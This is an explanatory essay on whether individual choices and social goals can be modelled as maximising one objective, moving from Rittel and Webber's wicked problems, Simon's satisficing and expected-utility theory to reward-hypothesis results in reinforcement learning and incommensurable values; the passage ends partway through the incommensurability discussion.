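# Can human decisions be modelled as optimising a single objective, and can a society agree on shared goals?

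## What optimising means, and why chess is the usual contrast

Optimising means choosing the available option that scores best on some measure. Engineers do this when they shape a wing, and airlines do it when they assign crews to flights. Economists have long described shoppers and firms as though they did it too. How far this description fits human decisions in general is an old dispute in ethics and economics. For one person, the question is whether everything that matters in choosing a job or a home can be combined into a single quantity to maximise. The problem is harder for a society, because its members disagree about what is worth having but must still settle on common laws and budgets. Writers on both subjects often use chess as the contrast because a chess player has a single, undisputed aim.

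### Choosing a flat

If a tenant is choosing between four flats, the flats are the options. The tenant cannot pay more than £1,400 a month. A limit like this is called a constraint, because it rules out options whatever their other merits.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute | Direct sun per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1,100 | 50 minutes | 2 hours |
| B | £1,300 | 25 minutes | 3 hours |
| C | £1,350 | 40 minutes | 6 hours |
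| D | £1,600 | 15 minutes | 7 hours |

The ceiling rules out D. Which of the remaining flats is best depends on the objective, the quantity the tenant is trying to maximise or minimise. The optimum is an option that no other permitted option beats on that quantity. It is A if the objective is low rent, B if it is a short commute, and C if it is light. A tenant who cares about all three needs rates of exchange between them. If a minute of commuting is as bad as £10 on the monthly rent, and a daily hour of sun is as good as £50 off it, the adjusted rents are £1,500 for A, £1,400 for B and £1,450 for C, so B is the optimum. If the hour of sun is worth £80 instead, the figures become £1,440, £1,310 and £1,270, and C is the optimum. C overtakes B when the value of an hour rises above about £67. The arithmetic is easy, but it is much harder to know whether an hour of sun is worth £50 or £80, and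 many tenants would have no such figure in mind until somebody asked for one.

Hours of sun are also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the tenant values, which is presumably a room that is pleasant to sit in. A room that gets six hours of sun through a window above a bus depot would score well but disappoint the tenant.

In *Limits of Optimization*, Carissimo and Korecki (2023) define optimising as choosing, from a set M of permitted options, an x such that f(x) ≥ f(m) for every m in M, where f is the objective. This requires f to rank every pair of options, a condition called completeness that some philosophers reject. Carissimo and Korecki insist that choosing f is a value judgement, which somebody makes before any optimising begins. If the tenant refuses to set rates of exchange, they can still rule out any flat that another flat beats on one count and at least matches on the rest.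 Economists call the remaining options the Pareto front. Here A, B and C all remain, since each is best at something, so the tenant still has to choose among all three.

### Chess and the planners

A chess player has none of this trouble. The rules fix which moves are legal in every position. The game has a definite end, usually checkmate, a resignation or a draw, and the result goes down as 1, ½ or 0. The two players want opposite results, yet they accept the same test of who has won. (A parent who lets a child win has some other aim, but it is not an aim in chess.)

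Even so, the point values are a convention, and changing them can change what a player should do. Under the usual scoring, a risky line with equal chances of winning and losing is worth ½ a point on average, the same as a safe draw. Some tournaments instead award three points for a win and one for a draw. The risky line is then worth 1½ points on average, against 1 for the draw, so a player who wants points should take the risk. Chess is still a clear case of optimising because the players accept the scoring before the first move.

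In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) applied the contrast to government. Horst Rittel taught design and Melvin Webber taught city planning at Berkeley. They wrote after a decade in which presidential commissions and budget offices had tried, with little success, to write down the nation's goals. Their examples of "tame" problems were solving an equation, working out the structure of a chemical compound and forcing checkmate in five moves. In each, the solver knows the task and can tell when it is done. They called nearly all public policy problems, such as where to put a freeway, how to set a tax rate and what to do about crime, "wicked", meaning stubborn and tricky rather than evil.

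Rittel and Webber gave wicked problems ten properties, several of which are the opposite of those found in chess. The rules of chess cover every situation that can arise, but nobody has listed the permissible ways of reducing street crime, which might include disarming the police or repealing the laws that make certain acts crimes. A chess problem is over once the player has solved it, whereas a planner stops when money or patience runs out. Building a freeway changes thousands of lives and cannot be undone, while a lost game seldom matters to anyone else. Wicked problems are also hard to define. If poverty means low income, the cause may lie in the national economy or in workers' lack of skills, and that lack of skills may come from problems in the schools or perhaps the health service. Choosing a diagnosis therefore also means choosing a remedy. Rittel and Webber concluded that an optimisation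 model comes too late to help with the hardest decisions, because people must first settle which options count and how to score them, and doing that "is the wicked part of the problem".

Rittel and Webber also argued that even a planner with perfect forecasts would face groups who judge the results by different values, so what one group considered a solution would be a problem for another. They therefore denied that a plural society has any undisputed public good. They observed that nearly all Americans had once seemed to share the aims of full employment, high productivity and a wide spread of consumer goods, but that by the early 1970s pollution and a new distaste for consumption were breaking up this consensus.

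These arguments support different conclusions. Irreversible moves, long chains of consequences and an open-ended list of options make an optimum hard to find even for a castaway whose only aim is to stay alive, so they are not evidence of more than one objective. The argument from disagreement is relevant to whether a society has a single objective, but it takes up only the last few pages of the paper.

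The sharp division between tame and wicked problems has not held up well. In the same year, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) that chess is well structured only while a player is considering a single move. Over a whole game, the opponent's replies keep changing the problem, and no move can be taken back. Simon saw no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and thought that problems mostly become well structured when somebody prepares them for a solver. For *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, Guy Peters and Matthew Tarpey surveyed policy experts, who saw few if any problems with all the wicked attributes. Joshua Newman and Brian Head, in *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017), challenged the division between social and technical questions. Using climate change, genetically modified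 food and hydraulic fracturing, where scientific knowledge is central to the debate, they argued that any policy problem can show wicked tendencies however much information the decision-makers have. Ben Sweeting, in *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems*, keeps wicked and tame as types of difficulty but does not assign one to science and the other to society.

Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe go furthest, rejecting the concept of wickedness altogether in *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2018). They trace the difficulty to political distance between the people asking about a problem, which can lie in their ideas, interests, institutions and practices. They argue that this distance becomes severe only where people openly maintain it. If they are right, the subject matter does not determine in advance whether people reach a shared public aim.

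### A clear aim and an optimum out of reach

Even when people agree on the objective, they still have to find the optimum. With best play on both sides, every chess position is won, drawn or lost, so a best move always exists. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated how many lines of play a complete search would have to cover. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations, and forty such pairs give 10^120. Programs now beat every human player by searching only a small selection of those lines and scoring positions approximately. Whether a machine can do a task is a separate question from whether the task has a single objective.

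Simon built a theory of choice on this gap between a well-defined best answer and a chooser's capacity to find it. The classical theory assumes that the chooser has a pay-off for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of the pay-offs and, where the outcome is uncertain, a probability for each. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. In the procedure he proposed, which he named satisficing, the chooser uses an "aspiration level" to divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then chooses the first option found whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

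A satisficing chess player looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position, checks the opponent's replies, and drops the move if one of them spoils it. Simon tried this method on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each side gave about 10^24 legal variations, using Shannon's figure of a thousand for each pair of moves, but the method required examining fewer than 100. Two positions are little evidence, but the psychological research that Adriaan de Groot pioneered in Amsterdam points the same way. Simon reports in *From substantive to procedural rationality* that expert players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before they move.

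Satisficing also requires no rates of exchange between objectives. Simon considered a person comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, which have no common measure. The person can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets them all. Our tenant might insist on a commute of at most 45 minutes and at least four hours of sun, and would then take flat C without deciding what an hour of sun is worth. The objectives have in effect become further constraints. The standards can also change, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when none appears.

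Economists often reply that satisficing is just optimisation with the cost of searching included. One of Simon's own examples seems to support them. Someone selling a house receives offers over several days and must accept or refuse each day's best before seeing the next day's. The lowest price the seller should accept today is what they could expect to get by refusing and acting optimally from tomorrow on. Calculating it requires the probabilities of offers on every later day. A seller who doesn't have them starts with a high price, watches what offers come in and adjusts. Simon answered that people generally don't know the cost of further search or how to weight different goods, so they can't do an optimisation that includes them, although an onlooker with better information could. This is a convincing account of how people choose, but it doesn't settle whether a seller who had the probabilities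 ought to use the formula.

Some everyday problems do have an optimum that people can find. Simon gives the example of the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements, which a standard method can find once someone supplies the requirements and prices. The economist George Stigler worked out such a diet for 1939 prices, consisting of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried beans. It was very cheap, but few people would call it the best way to eat.

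### The hope of calculating decisions

People wanted to replace judgement with calculation long before there were computers. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, proposed valuing each pleasure or pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness, and by the further pleasures or pains likely to follow from it. These values are totalled for each person an act affects, then across everyone affected, and the best act is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. This gives private conduct and public policy the same single objective. Bentham meant the procedure as a standard to keep in view and did not expect anyone to work through it before every decision.

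Benjamin Franklin described a humbler method to the chemist Joseph Priestley in 1772, which the economist John Kay retells in *Decision-making, John Kay's way*. Franklin divided a sheet of paper into two columns, listed reasons for and against over three or four days, and then estimated their weights. Where one reason seemed equal to two on the other side, he struck out all three, and he continued until he saw where the balance lay. He called this "moral or prudential algebra", but admitted that nobody can weigh reasons with the precision of algebra. Charles Darwin tried something similar in 1838 when deciding whether to marry. He listed children and companionship on one side, and visits to relatives and lost freedom on the other, but never added them up. Instead, his notes break off in dismay at the thought of a life of nothing but work, and end with the word "marry" written three times.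 He married Emma Wedgwood the next year.

Kay takes Franklin and Darwin as evidence that people mostly use such lists to justify decisions they have already made, which he calls "Franklin's Gambit". In City AM's *Making decisions in the real world*, he adds Franklin's joke that being reasonable is convenient because one can then find a reason for whatever one wants to do. This evidence is weak. The joke comes from Franklin's story of giving up a vegetarian diet when he smelled fried cod, and Darwin's list may have helped him by showing him which consideration he could not bear to lose. Kay's own experience is stronger evidence. He spent years building economic models for corporate clients and came to see that they used the models to justify conclusions they had already reached. He also argues that companies did worse once they set out to maximise shareholder value, and cites the chemicals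 firm ICI as a leading case, but he picked the cases himself and a company can decline for many reasons.

In *The Cult of Optimization*, published in The Ideas Letter, Phil Tinline describes how George Dantzig, a mathematician planning for the US Air Force in 1947, lost patience with commanders who said they had considered all the alternatives, when the number of alternatives was astronomical. Dantzig's simplex algorithm could find the best one, provided that someone first stated a precise "objective function". Three Stanford academics, Rob Reich, Mehran Sahami and Jeremy Weinstein, argue in *System Error* (2021) that this professional habit easily turns into "a more general orientation to life", and that technologists have applied optimisation in areas where it does not work. Tinline shares the worry, chiefly because people who optimise tend to neglect what they cannot measure. But he concedes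 that the method does not require a narrow aim, since a government could set strict limits on inequality as a constraint and accept the loss of efficiency. The complaint is about who picks the objective and where they apply it, not about Dantzig's mathematics.

### Four claims about maximising

People who argue over optimisation are often defending or attacking different claims, and the evidence for one may be worthless for another.

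The most modest claim is that people choose as if they were maximising something. Theorems show when a single number can summarise a person's choices in this way, and the economist Milton Friedman held that a theory built on this assumption needs only to predict well enough for its purpose. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), argues in reply that the successful predictions are seldom evidence for maximising over its rivals. For example, economists point out that people buy less of a thing when its price rises. But Gary Becker, a strong supporter of the classical theory, had shown that many other decision rules, some of them quite irrational, lead to the same result, because a higher price reduces what a buyer can afford.

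A bolder claim is that minds actually compute such a quantity and pick the option with the most of it. Simon thought researchers could test this directly, since they can observe people deciding, even second by second. A good result alone does not establish the claim. Carissimo and Korecki accept that neuroscientists have successfully modelled some acts of perception and attention as optimal, but deny that this shows an optimising process behind them. Kay gives the example of a hot stove. People snatch their hand away because it hurts, and the movement limits tissue damage even though nobody has calculated it.

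Whether rational people ought to maximise a single quantity is a normative question, so someone could consistently believe that everybody should and that nobody does. The answer depends heavily on what "rational" means. Simon called behaviour substantively rational if it suits a person's goals in the given circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. A chess player who searches sensibly and settles for a good move is procedurally rational, even if a better move was available.

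The remaining claim is that people should build institutions or machines to maximise an objective. An airline can sensibly schedule its crews this way even though no pilot or passenger has a single objective in life, but its success would be a poor reason to run a school the same way. Designers are also limited by what they can compute. Simon described two ways to deal with this. Designers can simplify the model until they can compute its optimum, or they can use a more realistic model and accept a good-enough answer. He regarded both as satisficing, because the optimum of a simplified model is only a good-enough answer to the real problem.

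## When a person's choices can be summarised by one number

The claim that people choose as if they were maximising something can be stated exactly in mathematics. The mathematical version starts with a person's preferences between pairs of options. It gives the conditions under which each option can be assigned a number so that ordering the options by number matches the person's own ranking. Economists call that number a utility.

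### Ranking options that are certain

Suppose a graduate has job offers in Aberdeen, Bristol and Cardiff and knows what each job would be like. She can score them by preference if her ranking meets two conditions. It must be complete: for any two jobs, she must either prefer one or rank them equally. It must also be transitive: if Aberdeen is at least as good as Bristol, and Bristol at least as good as Cardiff, then Aberdeen is at least as good as Cardiff. Anyone who ranks a finite set of options this way can list them in order, with ties on the same line, and number the lines from the bottom up. Choosing the best available option then means choosing the one with the highest number.

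The usual argument for transitivity is the "money pump". Suppose a graduate prefers a job in Aberdeen to one in Bristol, the Bristol job to one in Cardiff, and the Cardiff job to the one in Aberdeen. If she starts with the Cardiff job, she would pay a little to exchange it for Bristol, a little more to exchange Bristol for Aberdeen, and a little more again to return to Cardiff. She ends up with the same job and less money. But this works only if she considers each trade separately, and she could refuse the first one if she foresaw the sequence. Completeness has no defence this simple, and some philosophers reject it.

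These numbers record only order, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 100, 2 and 1. Order isn't enough once there is risk. Suppose the graduate could either take the Bristol job or toss a coin for Aberdeen or Cardiff. The toss has an average score of 2 under the first set, the same as Bristol, and 50.5 under the second. Her ranking of the three jobs gives no reason to prefer either set, so she can't use it to decide whether to toss the coin.

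### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), using an idea that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had in 1926. They measured how much more a person values one option than another by the risks the person would take to get it.

They called an option with known probabilities a lottery. The lottery pA + (1−p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The sign ≽ means "is at least as good as", and ~ means "is exactly as good as". A, B and C can be outcomes or lotteries.

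| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | The ranking has no loops | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for any p above 0 and below 1 |
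| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1−p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 |

The independence axiom has a simple rationale. If the graduate prefers Aberdeen to Bristol, she should prefer a coin toss between Aberdeen and Cardiff to one between Bristol and Cardiff. If the coin lands on the Cardiff side, she gets the same job either way, and if it doesn't, she gets the job she likes better. But people regularly violate the axiom in experiments.

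Continuity looks doubtful when the worst outcome is terrible. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, despite the small chance of being run over. The example counters people's claims that they never take such risks, though some people do refuse certain trades on principle.

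The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number called its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its outcome's probability.

Suppose the graduate prefers Aberdeen (A) to Bristol (B) and Bristol to Cardiff (C), and regards Bristol for certain as just as good as a 70% chance of Aberdeen with a 30% chance of Cardiff. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. She has to choose between two recruiters. The first offers a 60% chance of Aberdeen and a 40% chance of Cardiff, which has an expected utility of 0.6. The second offers a 90% chance of Bristol and a 10% chance of Cardiff, which has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63,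 so she should choose the second.

The axioms give the same answer without utilities. By independence, she can replace Bristol in the second recruiter's offer with the gamble she thinks equally good. This gives her a 90% chance of a 70% chance of Aberdeen, which is a 63% chance, with Cardiff otherwise. That is better than a 60% chance, so her one judgement about Bristol determines a choice she had never considered.

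The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. With 20 for Cardiff and 30 for Aberdeen, Bristol gets 27, and the two recruiters' offers come to 26 and 26.3, in the same order as before. Any function au + b works equally well if a is positive, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. It therefore makes no sense to call one job twice as good as another. Ratios of gaps do stay the same when the scale changes, so the gap between Bristol and Cardiff is 7/3 of the gap between Aberdeen and Bristol on both scales. Since each person's scale has its own zero and unit, the theorem also gives no way to compare one person's gain with another's.

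Maximising expected utility is different from maximising expected money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells an example from the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli (1738), in which a lottery ticket has even chances of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, yet it makes sense for a rich man to buy it for 9,000 and for a pauper to refuse. The pauper's caution fits the theorem, because 9,000 ducats can have more than half the utility of 20,000 for someone who owns very little.

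The theorem applies even to a single choice, if the person accepts the axioms. Another defence of expected utility appeals to the long run, because a gambler who places the same bet thousands of times will almost certainly average close to its expected value. This defence is weaker for choices such as a career or a spouse, which people make only a few times, with different stakes and odds each time.

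### What the numbers leave out

A utility of 0.7 for Bristol does not mean that the job would make the graduate 70% as happy as Aberdeen would. She might be delighted with any of the three jobs, while another graduate with the same preferences, including those over lotteries, might dread them all. The number also doesn't describe how she formed her preferences. Whether she compared spreadsheets, asked her mother or went by instinct, the theorem gives the same utilities as long as her preferences are the same and fit the axioms.

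Some writers have nonetheless used the theorem to argue that rational people really have utilities in their heads and act on them. That argument also assumes that anyone who can be represented as maximising expected utility really is doing so. Lyle Zynda, among others, has challenged this assumption, pointing out that the same preferences also fit a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability and who combines them with values by some other rule. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, conclude that such theorems can neither define a person's utilities nor justify the rule of maximising them.

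Zynda's point supports the first conclusion. The second is harder to accept in full, because someone who endorses all four axioms has a reason to choose as the theorem describes.

The graduate also rarely knows the probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theorem to such cases by deriving a person's probabilities as well as their utilities from their preferences. If she would rather win a prize if the Aberdeen offer comes through than win the same prize if the Bristol one does, she must think the Aberdeen offer is more likely. But Savage's method requires her to rank many more options. She needs preferences over every possible way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including an act that brings bliss to everyone even if a meteor has wiped out the human race.

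### Reading preferences off purchases

Some economists who distrust claims about what people think have tried to infer preferences from behaviour alone. Revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, assumes that a shopper prefers what they bought to anything else they could have afforded. If preference is nothing more than choice, completeness holds automatically, because a shopper always ends up with some basket of goods. The record of purchases doesn't show whether the shopper found the choice difficult.

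In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved which records of purchases fit a utility function. Suppose coffee costs £2 a bag and tea £1, and a shopper spends £9 on four bags of coffee and one of tea. The next week the prices swap, and she spends £9 on one bag of coffee and four of tea. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for £6, so she has chosen each basket over the other when the other was £3 cheaper. No utility function on which more is better can fit both choices. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including longer loops through many baskets.

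Afriat's theorem is that a finite record fits a utility function of this kind exactly when it satisfies the axiom. The function can also be continuous and concave, with concave meaning roughly that extra amounts add less and less. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) calls this remarkable, because the axiom follows from a much weaker assumption about the shopper. Afriat later proposed an index of how badly a record fails the axiom, based on how far every budget must shrink to remove the contradictions. For the coffee drinker, this index is two-thirds, since £9 has to fall to £6.

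Passing the test may mean little, because a shopper whose budget rises every week while prices stay the same cannot fail it, whatever she buys. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) also notes that many different utility functions can fit the same finite set of purchases, so a pass does not identify what she is maximising.

### Can any behaviour pass?

The coffee drinker may have had coffee-loving guests in the first week and tea-loving guests in the second, so that a bag of coffee was not the same good in both weeks. Her choices would then not violate the axioms. But if people can always redescribe their options like this, no choice could ever violate them.

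John Broome, a British philosopher and economist, developed the problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with a character called Maurice. Maurice chooses a trip to Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him. He chooses staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home because staying would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular. Maurice replies that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. This gives him four outcomes with a consistent ranking, from best to worst: home without cowardice, Rome, the mountains, home with cowardice.

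Taken to its limit, this approach makes the theory trivial. Whatever a person does, we can assign a utility of 1 to "doing exactly this, now, with these alternatives" and 0 to everything else. The person has then maximised utility, even if they decided by tossing a coin.

Broome replied that two outcomes should count as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, Maurice's four outcomes are all distinct and his preferences are consistent. If it isn't, he has only three outcomes and his preferences are irrational.

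Broome's principle preserves transitivity, but it requires somebody to judge which preferences are reasonable before anyone can check for consistency. This conflicts with the view, which many decision theorists take from David Hume, that reason tests only whether preferences are consistent with one another and with true beliefs, not whether they are sensible in themselves. Broome accepted this conflict and thought that Hume's followers had no good alternative. If he is right, the axioms are not neutral about values.

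In *Rational Preference* (1996), James Dreier proposed a simpler solution, which was to ask whether Maurice cares about the comparison. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences form a circle, he is irrational, but if he minds turning down the mountains to stay at home, he isn't. This lets Maurice decide what matters to him, although an observer then has to trust what he reports. Redescribing the outcomes also creates pairs that he can never choose between. Nobody could offer him a choice between the mountains and staying at home after turning down Rome, yet completeness requires him to rank the two.

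A third response is to accept that the theory excludes very little and use it to organise what we know about someone's beliefs and desires. This is reasonable, but anyone who does it can no longer claim to have discovered that people maximise. Edmonds argues in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals* that inferring a utility function from a choice and then using it to explain that choice is circular, unless the same function also predicts the person's other choices.

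Edmonds doubts that it usually will, and gives chess as an example. Early in a game, players judge positions by the number of pieces, control of the centre and time on the clock, and the trade-off between these changes with the position and the opponent. This example is weaker than his argument, because pieces and central squares are clues to the chance of winning, so their relative importance ought to vary even though the player has one aim throughout. The demand for predictions in new settings is still a good one, and the graduate's 0.7 meets it if she does choose the second recruiter.

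### Goals as a running total of rewards

Computer scientists also use a single objective in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number the program receives after each step. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of such rewards, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. It goes beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem because it requires the value of a whole course of events to be the sum of rewards received at each step.

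In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories and lotteries over histories. A history is a finite sequence of steps, each consisting of an observation and an action. If the preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history h has a utility u(h). The reward for each step can then be the change in utility it produces, and these rewards add up to the total change in utility over the history.

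The trouble is that this reward can depend on everything that has happened before. The reward for today's lunch might depend on every earlier lunch, and a program with limited memory could not work it out. Researchers usually want a "Markov" reward, which depends only on the latest step. For that, Bowling and colleagues needed a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. For any step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

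1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

where t·A means step t followed by A. The case γ(t) = 1 is the easiest to picture. Let t be a dull train journey, and let A and B be holidays in Rome and Paris. A coin toss decides between Rome after the train journey and Paris without it. Another decides between Paris after the train journey and Rome without it. The axiom requires the traveller to find the two tosses equally good. Each gives the same chance of either holiday and of the journey, and it must not matter which holiday the journey comes before.

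In terms of utility, the axiom becomes u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B). The quantity on each side is therefore the same whatever follows t, so it depends on t alone. Calling it r(t), the reward for step t, gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The utility of a history that starts with step t is the reward r(t) plus γ(t) times the utility of the rest. An empty history has a utility of 0. If three steps have rewards of 2, 1 and 5 and γ is always 0.9, the last step has a utility of 5, the last two have a utility of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and all three have a utility of 2 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 6.95. The utility of the rest counts in full if γ(t) is 1 and not at all if γ(t) is 0. Bowling and colleagues proved that such an r and γ exist if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

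Ordinary preferences can violate the fifth axiom, under which adding the same first step to two futures may shrink the gap between them but can never reverse their order. For example, someone who likes variety prefers fish tomorrow if they eat pasta today, and pasta tomorrow if they eat fish today.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already found tasks with this problem in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). In one, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, which can be any direction, and the reward can depend only on the agent's position and its move. Suppose the agent visits two squares in turn, whatever it does, and can go north or east from each. Going north twice must score more than going north then east, so the reward for going north from the second square must be higher than the reward for going east. But going east twice must score more than going east then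 north, which requires the opposite, so no reward of this kind can express the task.

Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable behaviours for each setting they tested, using small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets for which no Markov reward made all the acceptable behaviours equally good and better than the rest. They also gave an efficient method for finding a suitable reward where one exists. But they proved that even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know in advance where the agent will operate.

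The grid task is easy to fix by including the agent's last direction in its description of the present. Then a reward for repeating the last move depends only on the latest step. This is the same manoeuvre as Maurice's and has the same weakness. If the description may include the entire past, every preference that satisfies the first four axioms can be represented by a Markov reward, and the fifth axiom no longer rules out any of them.

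### One number or several

Bowling and colleagues also considered the complaint that one number is too crude for a goal with several parts. Their example is a driverless taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If the designer's preferences over all the possible journeys satisfy the axioms, the theorem guarantees that a single reward can represent that balance. It doesn't help the designer work out how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth.

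Some sensible-looking goals break the axioms. Suppose a taxi firm wants to make as many trips a day as possible while using no more than 100 kWh of energy a day on average. Plan A gives 10 trips for 100 kWh, plan B gives 14 for 120, and plan C gives 8 for 80. The firm prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. But suppose it tosses a coin every morning to choose between C and one of the other plans. Mixing A with C averages 9 trips for 90 kWh, while mixing B with C averages 11 trips for 100 kWh, which is within the limit. The firm now prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals like this can fall outside their definition. But the firm does not seem confused about what it wants, so the example also counts against requiring every rational goal to satisfy independence.

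Other researchers have kept the mathematical approach but use several numbers instead of one. Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that dropping the continuity axiom leads to utilities with several components. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) provides axioms for lexicographic rewards, which compare options on the most important component first and use the next only to break ties. A taxi whose reward puts safety first would never accept extra danger to save time. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact conditions under which a single Markov reward can express goals that involve several objectives, attitudes to risk, or what an agent could do as well as what it does.

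The best-known dispute over the single number began with *Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton. They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities arise because they help to maximise reward. A squirrel that maximises food, for instance, needs to perceive nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rival squirrels. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They accepted that maximising reward might explain a great deal, but denied that the reward could be a single number. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger and fear. An agent that tracks its objectives separately can adjust when their relative importance changes, while one trained on a fixed combination of them may have to learn again. They also thought that a powerful system with a single reward would be more likely to act dangerously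 or unethically.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Silver and his co-authors mainly asked what could produce intelligent behaviour, and a squirrel could become clever by pursuing food alone even if real squirrels have other drives. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case about design. A single reward can represent any fixed set of exchange rates between objectives, but the total doesn't show how much came from safety and how much from speed.

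Recent work has shifted from whether a reward exists to whether it is the right way to describe a goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem of Bowling and colleagues but argues that evolution involves a different kind of goal-directed behaviour. Its example is a bacterium, which seeks food and regulates its salt and acidity within one lifetime, while the goal these activities serve operates across generations. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) borrows from logic and linguistics the distinction between the form in which an agent represents a goal and what that representation means. This distinction helps in interpreting all these theorems, because they show which preferences someone could write down as a single number, but a person may hold those preferences in another form.

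## Options that cannot be ranked

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives a single utility function only to people with complete preferences. Many philosophers think a sensible person's preferences can be incomplete. Their standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student in occupied France, who had to choose between staying with his mother, who depended on him, and escaping to Britain to join the Free French. Neither option seemed better, but they did not seem equally good either. More information or advice would not have helped.

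### Three ways a comparison can fail

The followers of Pythagoras discovered that no unit fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal. "Incommensurable" originally described lengths like these, which have no common measure, although the diagonal is still longer than the side. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, argues that we can sometimes rank things even when their values also lack a common unit. Giving a bonus to Oxfam may be morally better than spending it on a new car, even if nothing measures how much better.

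The problem is more serious if two options have no ranking at all. Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, and the word has that meaning from here on.

Some comparisons make no sense. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, points out that the number four and beauty can't be compared for tastiness, because neither is the kind of thing that has a taste. Nobody faces a choice like this, so it is not a problem for a theory of choice. But it illustrates that one thing is better than another only in some respect. Paris may be better than Slough for a romantic weekend and worse for a cheap one.

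Completeness requires that options can be ranked, not that they share a common unit. Chang also thinks that the lack of a common unit undermines expected utility theory, but this doesn't seem to follow, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's method starts from a complete ranking of gambles and needs no unit beforehand.

### The lawyer and the clarinettist

Raz's best-known example is a person who could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses it to set out what Chang named the small improvement argument:

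1. Neither the legal career nor the musical career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved version of the legal career, say with higher pay, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical career.
4. Therefore the original two careers are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equal things is also better than the other. Adding a sock to one of two equally heavy suitcases, for example, makes it the heavier one. Likewise, if the two careers were equally good, a small pay rise in one would settle the choice, but many people find it obvious that it wouldn't.

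The second premise is safe as long as pay counts for something. Most of the dispute is about the first and third.

### Is the ranking unknown, or vague?

Perhaps one career is better and we don't know which. If music is better by a wide margin, the first premise is false, and the third is true only because the pay rise is too small to close the gap. Such ignorance is plausible with careers, since nobody can foresee how they will turn out.

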